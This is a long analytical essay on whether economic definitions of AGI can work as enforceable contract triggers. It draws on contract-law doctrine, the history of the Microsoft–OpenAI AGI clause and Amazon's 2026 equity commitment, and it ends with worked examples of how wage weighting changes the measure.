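# Can economic definitions of AGI work as enforceable triggers in contracts and regulation?

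## What a trigger clause is and what it needs to be enforceable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people across most intellectual work. There is no settled test for it, but companies have signed contracts and made public pledges under which someone's rights or duties change once AGI exists, and lawmakers have proposed rules that work the same way. The stated event or measurement that changes these legal rights or duties is called a trigger. The best-known definitions of AGI are economic, meaning that they define it by its effect on work, output or profit. Whether a judge could enforce a trigger based on such a definition depends partly on contract law and partly on economic measurement.

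Triggers are common in contracts. Suppose a drug company buys a laboratory and promises the former owners another $50 million if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the laboratory's heart drug by December 31, 2028. This clause has five parts. The event is the approval, and the evidence is the agency's approval letter, which is dated and public. The decision-maker is the agency, whose officials have no stake in the $50 million. The deadline is December 31, 2028, and the consequence is the payment.

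If the trigger is "the laboratory achieves AGI" instead of "the agency approves the heart drug", the date and the sum are just as clear. But the event is no longer clearly defined, no official letter records it, and no agency is in place to rule on whether it has happened.

### Conditions

American lawyers call the drug approval a condition. The standard definition comes from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law completed in 1981 by the American Law Institute, an organization of lawyers, judges and academics. The Restatement does not bind judges, but many follow it. Section 224, which Open Casebook's *Breach* reprints with the official comments, defines a condition as an event, not certain to occur, that must occur before a party has to perform. If a homeowner promises to pay a painter thirty days after the job is done, the passing of the thirty days is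 not a condition, because they are certain to pass.

When a condition fails, the duty that depends on it never comes due, and usually nobody has broken a promise. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, an investor gives an inventor $10,000 to perfect an invention, and the inventor promises to repay it only out of patent royalties received during the inventor's lifetime. The inventor works hard, fails, and dies after six years. The investor gets nothing back, because a party whose rights depend on a technology takes the risk that it never arrives.

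Some triggers end rights instead of starting them, as the AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI was originally meant to do. The Restatement has separate rules for events that extinguish a duty already due, but showing that the event happened poses the same practical problem.

Under the Restatement's official comments, a condition can occur or fail without anyone knowing. In their example, a cargo owner owes freight only if the ship sails directly to Portsmouth. The ship stops at another port, and the owner refuses to pay without knowing about the stop. The refusal is still justified. If a clause's condition is AGI itself, the parties' rights may likewise change months before anyone thinks to argue about it. A clause conditioned on a *declaration* of AGI avoids this problem because a declaration has a date, but the outcome then depends heavily on whoever makes the declaration.

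The drafter of an AGI clause should also make clear whether a test score or profit figure is the triggering event or only evidence of it. The same ambiguity can arise in insurance. Suppose an insurer covers a shopkeeper against burglary of a safe, provided the burglar's force leaves visible marks on the outside of all the safe's doors. A burglar picks the lock of the outer door, leaving no marks, and punches out the inner one. If the marks were only meant as proof of a real burglary, other good proof will do and the insurer must pay.

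### How definite the words must be

Section 33 of the Restatement requires the terms of a contract to be reasonably certain. They are certain enough if they give a judge "a basis for determining the existence of a breach" and for choosing a remedy. *New York's Requirements for Contractual Definiteness* (Barondes, 2022) identifies two concerns behind the rule. A court cannot enforce terms it cannot apply, and very vague terms may show that the parties never really agreed.

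Courts do sometimes enforce vague terms, however, and it is hard to predict when. CALI's online casebook *Which Promises are Enforced?* includes two employment cases that illustrate this. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), a New York architect had promised a draftsman "a fair share of my profits". The court refused to enforce the promise because a fair share could be anything from a token sum to a large part of the profits. In *Corthell v. Summit Thread Co.* (1933), an employee in Maine had agreed to hand over future inventions in return for "reasonable recognition". That court read the phrase as reasonable compensation and enforced the agreement. The two phrases are about equally vague. A plausible explanation for the different outcomes is that a court can work out what services or property are worth from what others pay, but there was no outside standard for the draftsman's share of the profits.

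Later cases support this. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's 2019 report on agreements made before advanced AI and meant to survive its arrival, compares two publishing disputes. A duty to market books with "due professional skill and competence" was enforceable because the book trade has standards that a judge can consult. A duty to use "best efforts" to agree on a contract renewal was not, because there was nothing to measure the efforts against. New York's highest court has gone further and held that a judge should look for an outside standard before rejecting a term as indefinite. The same court refused to enforce a lease renewal at a rent "to be agreed upon", but added that the clause would have been enforceable if it had included a method for calculating the rent or referred to an objective outside event.

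Judges are less forgiving of indefinite terms than the textbooks suggest, at least in New York. Barondes reviewed 82 modern opinions and found courts insisting on definiteness even for terms that look minor. In one 2018 case, a company held an exclusive license to provide satellite and internet service at a residential facility. It lost its contract claim because the agreement lacked a price for the internet service, even though the company argued that the residents, not the facility, were to pay. Yet a federal judge in the same state let a claim proceed over a bonus that depended on a contractor's "overall contribution to the Company".

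An economic AGI trigger is closer to the promise in *Varney* than to the book marketers' contract, because no trade practice gives "most economically valuable work" a settled meaning. Still, if two well-advised companies have performed under a contract for years, a judge has good reason to think they meant something by the trigger, and it seems unlikely to fail completely for vagueness. The more likely danger is a lack of proof. In *Varney*, Benjamin Cardozo, later a Supreme Court justice, did not think a promise of a fair share was always too vague to enforce. In his view, the draftsman lost because he supplied no data from which anyone could compute the share. A company that claims AGI has arrived could likewise lose for lack of proof, even if the clause is valid.

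### What the parties know and what they can prove

Economists who study contracts distinguish facts that the parties can observe from facts that they can verify, meaning prove to an outside decision-maker. O'Keefe borrows an example from the legal scholar Richard Craswell, in which the ideal contract would excuse a seller whenever production costs rise by more than 127 percent. If costs could be measured perfectly, a court could simply apply that number. But real costs include the other business a seller gave up, which both parties may understand well and a judge would struggle to evaluate. Other facts, such as a change in a consumer's tastes, are observable only to that consumer.

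The economist Oliver Hart gives the example of his own book, for which his royalty depended on sales. Readers can judge the book's quality, but a royalty based on quality could not be enforced, because neither Hart nor the publisher could prove in a dispute that the book met an agreed standard. Economic AGI triggers similarly use profit, or the share of work that machines can do, in place of a capability that insiders may recognize but would find hard to prove. These measures have the same weakness as book sales. A bad book can sell well, and an economic trigger can be met without the capability it stands for.

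Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, quote Hart's example but think the conclusion is too strong. They argue that courts never observe facts directly. Even when a contract calls for a part of an exact width, the judge relies on testimony and cross-examination instead of measuring the part. In a civil case, the party with the burden of proof only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. On this view, a fact is nonverifiable when proving it would cost more than the clause is worth.

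With billions of dollars at stake, the parties could afford extensive testing and expert evidence, so it may be possible to prove that AGI has been reached. But Scott and Triantis point out that litigants keep spending as long as the next piece of evidence improves their own expected result, even when the spending is wasteful overall. An AGI trigger with large sums at stake and a vague threshold would invite that kind of lawsuit.

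### Rules, standards and gaps

Lawyers call a term a rule if its content is set in advance, such as a number or a date, and a standard if someone has to judge its content later, such as "reasonable" or "material". A clause that takes effect at a stated profit is close to a rule, but one that takes effect when AI outperforms people at most valuable work is a standard, even though it sounds factual.

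*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains the choice between the two by cost. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to follow and enforce, because people must predict how a judge will apply them and the judge must then decide what they require. Scott and Triantis apply this to contracts. If a contract calls for a widget that weighs ten pounds, the parties have chosen the measure and a court only has to determine the widget's weight. If it calls for a widget "of merchantable quality", the court must first decide which features matter and how much. Parties often accept that later expense to save effort at the start. Of 24,965 contracts in one research database in 2005, about 17 percent contained the phrase "best efforts" and 53 percent the word "reasonable".

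Thomas argues in *Rational Contract Design* (2025) that drafters don't weigh these costs so methodically, because negotiators hide information and try to minimize their own costs rather than the joint total, and because people can't make a full comparison anyway. Vagueness can also be deliberate, as *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010) proposes for material adverse change clauses, which let a buyer withdraw from an acquisition if the target's business seriously worsens. Either account could fit an AGI clause. A party that expects to hold most of the evidence may be content with a vague trigger.

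Even careful and candid parties leave gaps in their contracts. O'Keefe gives the usual reasons: negotiation takes time, money and goodwill, people overlook bad outcomes, and nobody knows for certain how a court will read the words. Advanced AI adds three more problems, which O'Keefe distinguishes with everyday examples.

Uncertainty means knowing the possible outcomes but not which one will occur, as with a coin toss. Indeterminacy means not knowing what all the possible outcomes are, as with a die whose number of sides is unknown. Unfamiliarity means knowing what will happen but having no experience of it, as with a first visit to a country. Drafters can handle uncertainty alone by writing a term for each outcome, provided there are not too many. Indeterminacy and unfamiliarity are harder because nobody can write terms for outcomes they have not identified, or sensible terms for a world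 they cannot picture. If the date of AGI were the only unknown, drafters would face only uncertainty. But they also don't know whether AGI will come as one system or as a gradual spread of many, or what a license or a share of profits would be worth afterwards. Those are problems of indeterminacy and unfamiliarity.

O'Keefe also concedes that there may be no clear boundary between the world before advanced AI and the world after it, and assumes one only to simplify the analysis. The drafter of a trigger clause has to define that boundary rather than assume it.

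O'Keefe mainly recommends that parties commit in advance to accepting some decisions made later by people who will know more, within limits set at the start. That favors standards over fixed rules. A fixed speed limit, an example O'Keefe takes from the economist Isaac Ehrlich and the judge Richard Posner, prohibits some safe fast driving and allows some dangerous slow driving, and the mismatch gets worse as conditions vary more. But rules are more definite and make it easier to prove whether a condition has been met, and an AGI trigger needs that proof as well as the flexibility of a standard.

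### Economic and cognitive definitions of AGI

The leading economic definition of AGI, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A similar definition, common in expert surveys, is machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists both and notes that OpenAI's wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Cognitive definitions are based on mental abilities instead. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, memory and speed, and score them with tests adapted from human psychology. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored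 57 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the score does not directly predict automation, so a system could pass their test before it had any effect on company payrolls.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the economic definition because paid work is only a subset of tasks, so a system defined by it is not general. This objection hardly matters to a contract, where the parties can give a word any meaning they like, though it may be right about intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026) makes a more relevant criticism in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which rates how well each definition would let independent judges reach a verdict. OpenAI's definition gets only "partial" on all five criteria: a workable test, breadth, clarity about autonomy, a stated comparison group and stability over time. The cognitive approach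 of Hendrycks and colleagues gets "high" on three of them. One author assigned these scores, and no second rater has checked them.

Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can adjudicate contractual rights or regulatory triggers until someone has defined the category they invoke. Two companies signing a contract, however, only need to agree with each other on a definition of AGI that an outsider can apply. A legislature has a harder job because its definition binds people who never accepted it.

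### Five questions for any trigger

The drug contract answers all five of the following questions without much trouble. An AGI trigger has to answer them too.

1. Can the parties specify the event? A judge must be able to tell from the words, or from some outside standard to which they lead, what would count as the event and what would not.

2. Can anyone measure it? A clear definition is of little use if the facts it calls for do not exist, or if only one side holds them.

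3. Can someone decide it? Contracts often name a person or institution, such as an architect who certifies a building or a bank that approves a mortgage. These deciders apply methods that their professions already have.

4. Can the parties protect it from manipulation? The law helps to some extent. If the owner's architect refuses a certificate for properly finished work because of collusion with the owner, the builder can collect the price without it. If a house sale depends on a bank's approval of the buyer's mortgage, a court will require the buyer to make reasonable efforts to get it. But the injured party has to find out about the misconduct and prove it.

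5. Can a court remedy a breach? Under section 344 of the Restatement, in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, a court may protect a party's expectation (the position that performance would have brought), its reliance (the position it would have been in with no contract), or its claim to the return of benefits it gave the other side. A missed payment of $50 million is easy to put right. Putting a price on lost access to an AI system that nobody has ever sold is much harder, and by the time a court gets to it the system may already have changed what the parties' businesses are worth.

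## The AGI clauses signed so far

The best-known AGI clause was in the 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, which the companies changed at least three times. Since April 2026, the main payments and licenses between them have run to fixed dates instead. OpenAI also signed a $35 billion investment agreement with Amazon in February 2026 that may have contained a similar trigger. Neither contract is fully public, so some details come only from press reports.

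### The 2019 contract

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and supplied computing power in exchange for access to its technology. OpenAI said at the time that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

The contract itself became public in 2026, as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news item from The Verge, the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's charter has the same definition, except that it uses the plural "systems." If the drafters chose the singular deliberately, a collection of specialized programs that together outperformed people at most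 work would not have counted as AGI.

OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether AGI had been reached. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless the board decided that the AI could outsmart humans. The report mentioned no right for Microsoft to object. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, so Microsoft seemed to be giving up little. The clause let OpenAI, which had a nonprofit parent, take a commercial investor's money without giving up control of the technology it existed to build.

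Accounts differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified about the early agreements at the trial. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, those agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, which could mean that Microsoft kept the older models but got no new ones. Willison describes a harsher clause that would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft would then have lost even the models already running in its products, such as its assistant Copilot. OpenAI's phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits the milder reading better, but it comes from an announcement, not the contract.

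### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, bringing its total investment to $13 billion. That year's agreement reportedly added a second test, "sufficient AGI", which is publicly known only through press reports. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which said that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors. Microsoft could reportedly dispute a claim that OpenAI had passed the test, but only on reasonable grounds.

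The figure makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, and the threshold was the amount it needed to pay them in full. Microsoft would not lose access to the technology until it could, at least in principle, earn enough to repay Microsoft's investment in full.

The reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profit, so OpenAI did not need to have earned the money. This version was easier to enforce than a decision by OpenAI's board alone, because judges have experience deciding whether a party has withheld its agreement unreasonably. But in a dispute, they would have had to judge Microsoft's objection against projected profits from a system that OpenAI might not yet have sold to anyone.

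The threshold may also have risen. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion. A footnote showed a 20 percent annual increase beginning in 2025, which GeekWire noted in its report of the testimony could roughly double the return within four years. If the AGI test followed the investors' maximum return, the $100 billion threshold might have grown to about $200 billion over the same period. The press reports give only the $100 billion figure.

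Microsoft had some view of OpenAI's progress. Piedmont Exedra reports that, over three investments, Microsoft gained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI and a say in major decisions that affected how OpenAI commercialized its technology. Microsoft's staff might have been able to tell whether OpenAI had made a breakthrough, but it is less certain that they could have proved it to a judge.

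### The expert panel of October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) explains that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval, and that the companies negotiated a new contract in the process. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), published on October 28, summarizes that contract. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration.

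AGI would no longer end Microsoft's main license. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". But several other terms still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's license stayed exclusive until AGI. So did the right of Azure, its cloud service, to be the only host of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.
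- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. These rights also covered models that OpenAI built only for research or internal use.
- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, though over a longer period than before.
- Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which, according to The Decoder, had been off the table until 2030. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power.

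Microsoft would therefore have lost much less from verification than under the old terms. It would have kept the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and adjusting the models, but lost exclusivity, the research methods and a large stream of income.

The summary ties these terms to three different moments. Exclusivity lasts "until" AGI, the computing limits apply before AGI is "declared", and the revenue share continues until the panel "verifies" it. If the panel had taken a year to decide, Microsoft might have been free of the computing limits for that year while still collecting its share of revenue. The summary leaves unclear whether exclusivity would have ended on the day the technology existed, the day OpenAI declared it or the day the panel agreed, though the full contract may specify this.

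The summary also gives no definition of AGI for the panel to apply. The reported profit test probably no longer had a basis, because it referred to a maximum that disappeared when the same restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. As TechRadar pointed out at the time, the companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or how they would decide.

OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in the panel's answer. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary from early 2026, puts Microsoft's revenue share at about 20 percent and says it would essentially disappear with AGI. Microsoft also owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, but its shares would have recovered only part of the lost income. The chief executives already disagreed in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI"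 and that people hardly noticed. Nadella had dismissed AGI milestones as benchmark hacking and proposed measuring success by whether the world economy grew at 10 percent. Altman's remark was not a declaration under the contract, but it suggests that OpenAI could have made one in good faith while Microsoft, also in good faith, thought AGI was many years away.

### From "unchanged" to fixed dates

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round that included Amazon, a direct competitor of Microsoft in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether anyone had achieved it "remains the same" (OpenAI, 2026). They did not include the definition in the statement.

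The arrangement lasted two more months, until OpenAI (2026) announced amended terms on April 27 in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share.

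The companies did not disclose the cap. The Information reported that it is $38 billion, according to GeekWire's trial report. At 20 percent of revenue, OpenAI would reach that cap after earning about $190 billion.

The announcement does not use the term AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, says the phrase about technology progress apparently refers to the AGI clause, and Willison takes the phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies. Field agrees and adds that the panel is gone too, so OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

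They are clearly right about the license and the revenue share. Both now end on dates that anyone can check, so neither needs a definition or a panel. But the announcement does not mention Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods or the limits on computing power, both of which depended on AGI as of October 2025. Field's account implies that the companies dropped those triggers too, but the published terms do not show whether they did.

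### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It would pay $15 billion by the end of March and the other $35 billion later. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter agreement that Amazon filed with the US securities regulator, sets the terms for the $35 billion. Most of it is public, unlike the Microsoft contract, so it is easier to study how it works.

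Two events could force Amazon to buy all the remaining shares. One was a plan by OpenAI to list its shares on a stock exchange. OpenAI had to notify Amazon of the plan, and payment was due four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its registration statement, whichever was later. Like the drug approval, a public filing with a regulator is hard to dispute.

The other was a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon redacted the definition, stating that the omitted information was not material and was of a kind that it treats as confidential. The unredacted text required OpenAI to give Amazon written notice within two business days of the event, and Amazon to pay five business days after receiving the notice. If OpenAI gave notice late, Amazon still had to pay, but it got one extra day for each day of delay. Amazon's obligation therefore depended on the event itself,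 and the notice determined only when payment was due.

The visible text has no panel or other procedure for resolving a dispute over whether the event had happened, though the redacted definition might contain one. If it does not, Amazon's only real choice would have been to refuse to pay and defend itself in court, and it would have had five business days to decide.

Amazon's duty to pay had its own conditions. OpenAI could not be insolvent or have agreed to sell itself, and Amazon needed any required regulatory approvals. Amazon also redacted further conditions involving a "Specified Event" and the companies' commercial agreements. The whole commitment would end if either company validly terminated their separate collaboration agreement, which is not public. It also had a long-stop date of December 31, 2028, when it would end even if the redacted event had never occurred or the parties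 were still arguing about it.

The letter is also unusually clear about remedies. Either company could ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires instead of paying compensation, and both agreed not to argue that such an order would be inappropriate. Damages could not exceed the unpaid part of the $35 billion, except in cases of fraud or willful misconduct. Delaware law governs the letter, and disputes go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which decides cases without a jury. A judge who found that the event had occurred could therefore order Amazon to buy the shares at the agreed price without having to estimate what AGI was worth.

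It has not been proved that the event triggering Amazon's $35 billion payment was AGI. According to the Reuters commentary, The Information reported that the money could depend on a public listing or on AGI. GeekWire's account of the filing mentions similar speculation by The Verge and others, but says Altman signaled otherwise when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His statement doesn't rule out an AGI trigger. The Microsoft contract took rights away at AGI, whereas the Amazon event required a payment, so what Altman said could be true even if AGI released the money.

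No one had to answer that question, because the letter let Amazon buy any of the remaining shares at any time before a listing, at a price fixed in February, even if OpenAI had met no milestone. Amazon had paid the full $35 billion by the end of July 2026. Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI had met a milestone by then. According to 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI* (2026), an AI-written Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article, the two milestones were a public listing and a major breakthrough in AI technology, and OpenAI had met neither. The summary is a weak source, but its account is consistent with Amazon's right to pay early. It also reports that OpenAI expected to start the listing process in 2027.

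### Why the companies moved away from the triggers

OpenAI's stated reasons for the April terms were simplicity, flexibility and greater predictability. The last reason is plausible because OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public, and investors would have wanted to know how long it would keep paying Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue. Under the October contract, that depended on an unpublished definition and a panel whose members nobody had named, whereas the April terms stop the payments at the end of 2030, or earlier if they reach the cap.

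OpenAI also needed other cloud companies. Field describes its search for more computing power and business customers, and its quarrels with Microsoft over limits on where it could buy and sell. The *Financial Times*, as 金融界 summarizes it, reported that Microsoft had considered legal action because OpenAI's deal with Amazon might breach OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The April amendment removed that obstacle, and people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after that. On this account, Amazon bypassed its own trigger because it valued access to OpenAI as a cloud customer more than any milestone.

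By then the chief executives had little faith in the term. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, as The Decoder points out in an article on how much money still depended on it. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came. Waiting to define the goal may be a reasonable way to run a laboratory, but it would work poorly in a contract, because one party would write the definition after seeing the result.

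This history is weaker evidence against AGI clauses than it looks. OpenAI never formally declared AGI, so nobody tested the clause before a panel or a judge. OpenAI also needed more computing power, which might have forced a new contract even if the definition had been perfect. The order of the changes is more informative. When AGI seemed remote, Microsoft was willing to let its access to OpenAI's technology depend on the AGI trigger. As AI improved and the sums grew, the companies replaced the trigger with calendar dates, first for the main license and then for the revenue share.

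The table sets out the versions in order, with the Amazon commitment for comparison.

| Date | Definition or event | Who decides, and who may object | What follows | What the public record rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board; no reported right for Microsoft to object | Microsoft gets no rights to technology after AGI, and may lose existing rights | Trial exhibit for the definition, as quoted in the press; testimony and press reports for the rest |
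| 2023 | "Sufficient AGI": the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI; Microsoft may object, but not unreasonably | Microsoft loses rights, as before | Press reports only |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI declares and an independent panel verifies | Exclusivity, research rights and revenue share end; the license to models and products continues through 2032 | Company announcement; press reports for the 20 percent share |
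| February 2026 | "Unchanged", but still not published | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 | Joint company statement |
| April 2026 | None for the license or the revenue share | Nobody needs to decide | License runs through 2032; revenue share runs through 2030, up to a cap | Company announcement; press reports for the $38 billion cap and the end of the panel |
| Amazon, February 2026 | A redacted event, or a public listing | OpenAI gives notice; no visible procedure for objections | Amazon buys the remaining $35 billion of shares; the duty expires at the end of 2028 | Filed letter; press reports for any link to AGI |

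## What "most economically valuable work" leaves undefined

Suppose OpenAI's board had declared that the company had reached AGI, as OpenAI and Microsoft defined it in 2019, and Microsoft had disputed this in court. A judge would have had to decide whether OpenAI had built "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Almost the same words describe the company's mission in OpenAI's charter, where they don't need to be exact. But nearly every one of them has at least two reasonable meanings, and the judge's choice between them could have decided the case.

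### The wording, term by term

The contract's singular "system" is ambiguous because AI products combine several parts. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter critical of AI hype, uses chess as an example. Language models are mediocre players at best, but a model that can search the web and run code could download a chess engine and beat anyone. OpenAI would presumably count the model and the engine as one system, and Microsoft would answer that someone else's program had won the game. A similar question arises over scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and act. Some people think models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right scaffolding. Todd replies in *Do we already have AGI?* that if nobody has built the scaffolding, AGI does not exist yet.

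OpenAI's definition gives no test for "highly autonomous". The computer scientist Togelius (2025), who tried to write the most defensible economic definition, requires a system to work from minimal instruction, perhaps a simple prompt or a single example. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets a higher bar by including complex projects that last for months. A system might meet the first standard by drafting a contract from one prompt but fail the second by losing track of a six-month merger. The sensible reading of "autonomous" is that the system needs no more help than a person in the same job would, but the parties didn't write that down. The word can hardly mean free of all supervision, since partners in a law firm check junior lawyers' work too.

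The definition also leaves open which "humans" AI must outperform. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that it could mean the best person at a task, a randomly chosen person or an average of everyone. Todd rejects the random person because employers hire specialists for most jobs. Todd describes a Google DeepMind framework that instead compares AI with skilled people and sets separate levels at the 50th percentile, at the 90th, and above all of them. An AI system better than 60 percent of accountants would reach only the lowest of these levels. A reader commenting on Todd's essay adds that people's abilities vary enormously with the tools and time they get. By the time of a trial, most accountants might be using the system in dispute, and an accountant with the system may well do better than the system alone.

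"Outperforms" could refer to quality, speed or cost. An AI that translates a manual slightly worse than a professional would, but in a minute and for a few cents, outperforms the professional on speed and cost but not on quality. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, avoided this problem by asking about machines that work "better and more cheaply than human workers". Togelius requires only that the system be competitive with an average professional on quality, speed and cost. Equal performance is also enough for Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), whose definition in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* requires AI to "match or exceed" humans.

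Todd reads OpenAI's definition as a hiring test, which an AI passes if you would rather hire it than a person for almost any job. The test has the advantage of combining quality, speed and cost in a single decision that employers routinely make. But an employer might prefer a person for other reasons, such as having someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Some work also loses its point if a machine does it. Respondents to the survey were told to ignore cases like jury service, and Todd sets aside certain kinds of art.

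Togelius, METR, and Negele and colleagues all leave out physical work. OpenAI's definition contains no such exception, and people pay for plumbing, so on an ordinary reading Microsoft could insist on capable robots as well as capable software. But a judge who measured value by pay would give no weight to unpaid work such as raising children, even though it is valuable by any normal standard.

### Half of what?

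In ordinary English "most" means more than half, but people who define AGI economically often require more. Togelius asks for 90 percent of economically important tasks. Fletcher and Khan report that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks for 50 percent of "money-weighted" jobs. An AI passes Mann's test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Weighting by money makes a highly paid job count for more than a poorly paid one. OpenAI's definition neither requires nor rules out this weighting.

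An invented economy shows how much the weighting matters. It has five kinds of work, and AI does better than people at some share of the tasks in each. AI's coverage of the whole economy is the weighted average of those shares. The bottom row shows this coverage for each set of weights.

| Kind of work | Tasks on which AI wins (%) | Share of wages (%) | Share of workers (%) | Share of wages after the pay cut (%) |
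|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and analysis | 90 | 20 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Office administration | 80 | 20 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Teaching and nursing | 30 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Construction and transport | 10 | 25 | 30 | 31.25 |
| Customer service | 70 | 15 | 15 | 18.75 |
| **AI's coverage** | | **53** | **46** | **45** |

AI covers 53 percent of the work when jobs are weighted by wages, so OpenAI wins the lawsuit, but Microsoft wins if they are weighted by number of workers, because the share falls to 46 percent. The gap comes mainly from software and analysis, where AI is strongest, because these jobs employ a tenth of the workers but account for a fifth of the pay. Counting hours instead of workers would give another figure if some of the jobs are mostly part-time.

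The parties could also count whole jobs instead of tasks. AI outperforms people on most of the tasks in three of the five kinds of work. Those three account for 55 percent of wages but 45 percent of workers, so whether AI meets the definition still depends on which weighting the parties use. Counting tasks without weights is worse, because the total depends on how finely someone has divided the work, and "prepare the accounts" can be one task or thirty.

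The survey of AI researchers suggests that the difference between tasks and jobs matters. In 2023, it asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers should have been close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The forecasts are old, but a 69-year gap between two descriptions of what looks like the same event suggests that experts may not interpret a trigger the same way. The survey paper calls the gap surprising and can't fully explain it. The two groups also answered slightly different sets of questions, which may account for part of it.

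The best reading of OpenAI's definition seems to be that it measures work by wages, because "economically valuable" suggests money. But Microsoft could reasonably argue that "most work" means the work that most people do.

### Base-year weights and current weights

Even if both companies accepted wages as the measure, they would still have to agree on which workers' wages to count and from what year. Farming employs a much larger share of workers in India than in the United States, so a system could meet the definition based on American wages but not on global ones. Choosing the year is harder because AI can change how wages are distributed across jobs.

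Suppose that automation halves pay in software and office administration, while the number of workers and everyone else's pay stay the same. Total wages fall from 100 to 80, and the share from software and office administration falls from 40 to 25 percent. AI's coverage drops to 45 percent, as the last column of the table shows. The system is as capable as before, but it now fails a test it passed under the old weights, because it has lowered pay for the work it does best.

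Economists know this problem from measuring inflation. Say a family buys 10 kilos of beef at $10 and 10 kilos of chicken at $5. Beef doubles to $20, chicken stays at $5, and the family switches to 4 kilos of beef and 16 of chicken. The old basket used to cost $150 and now costs $250, a rise of 67 percent. The new basket would have cost $120 at the old prices and now costs $160, a rise of 33 percent. A fixed-base index, also called a Laspeyres index, uses the old basket, and a current-weight or Paasche index uses the new one. With *p* for prices, *q* for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the base year and the current year, the formulas are:

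- Laspeyres = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀
- Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. In a measure of AI's coverage, the shares of tasks that AI wins replace prices, and wage shares replace quantities.

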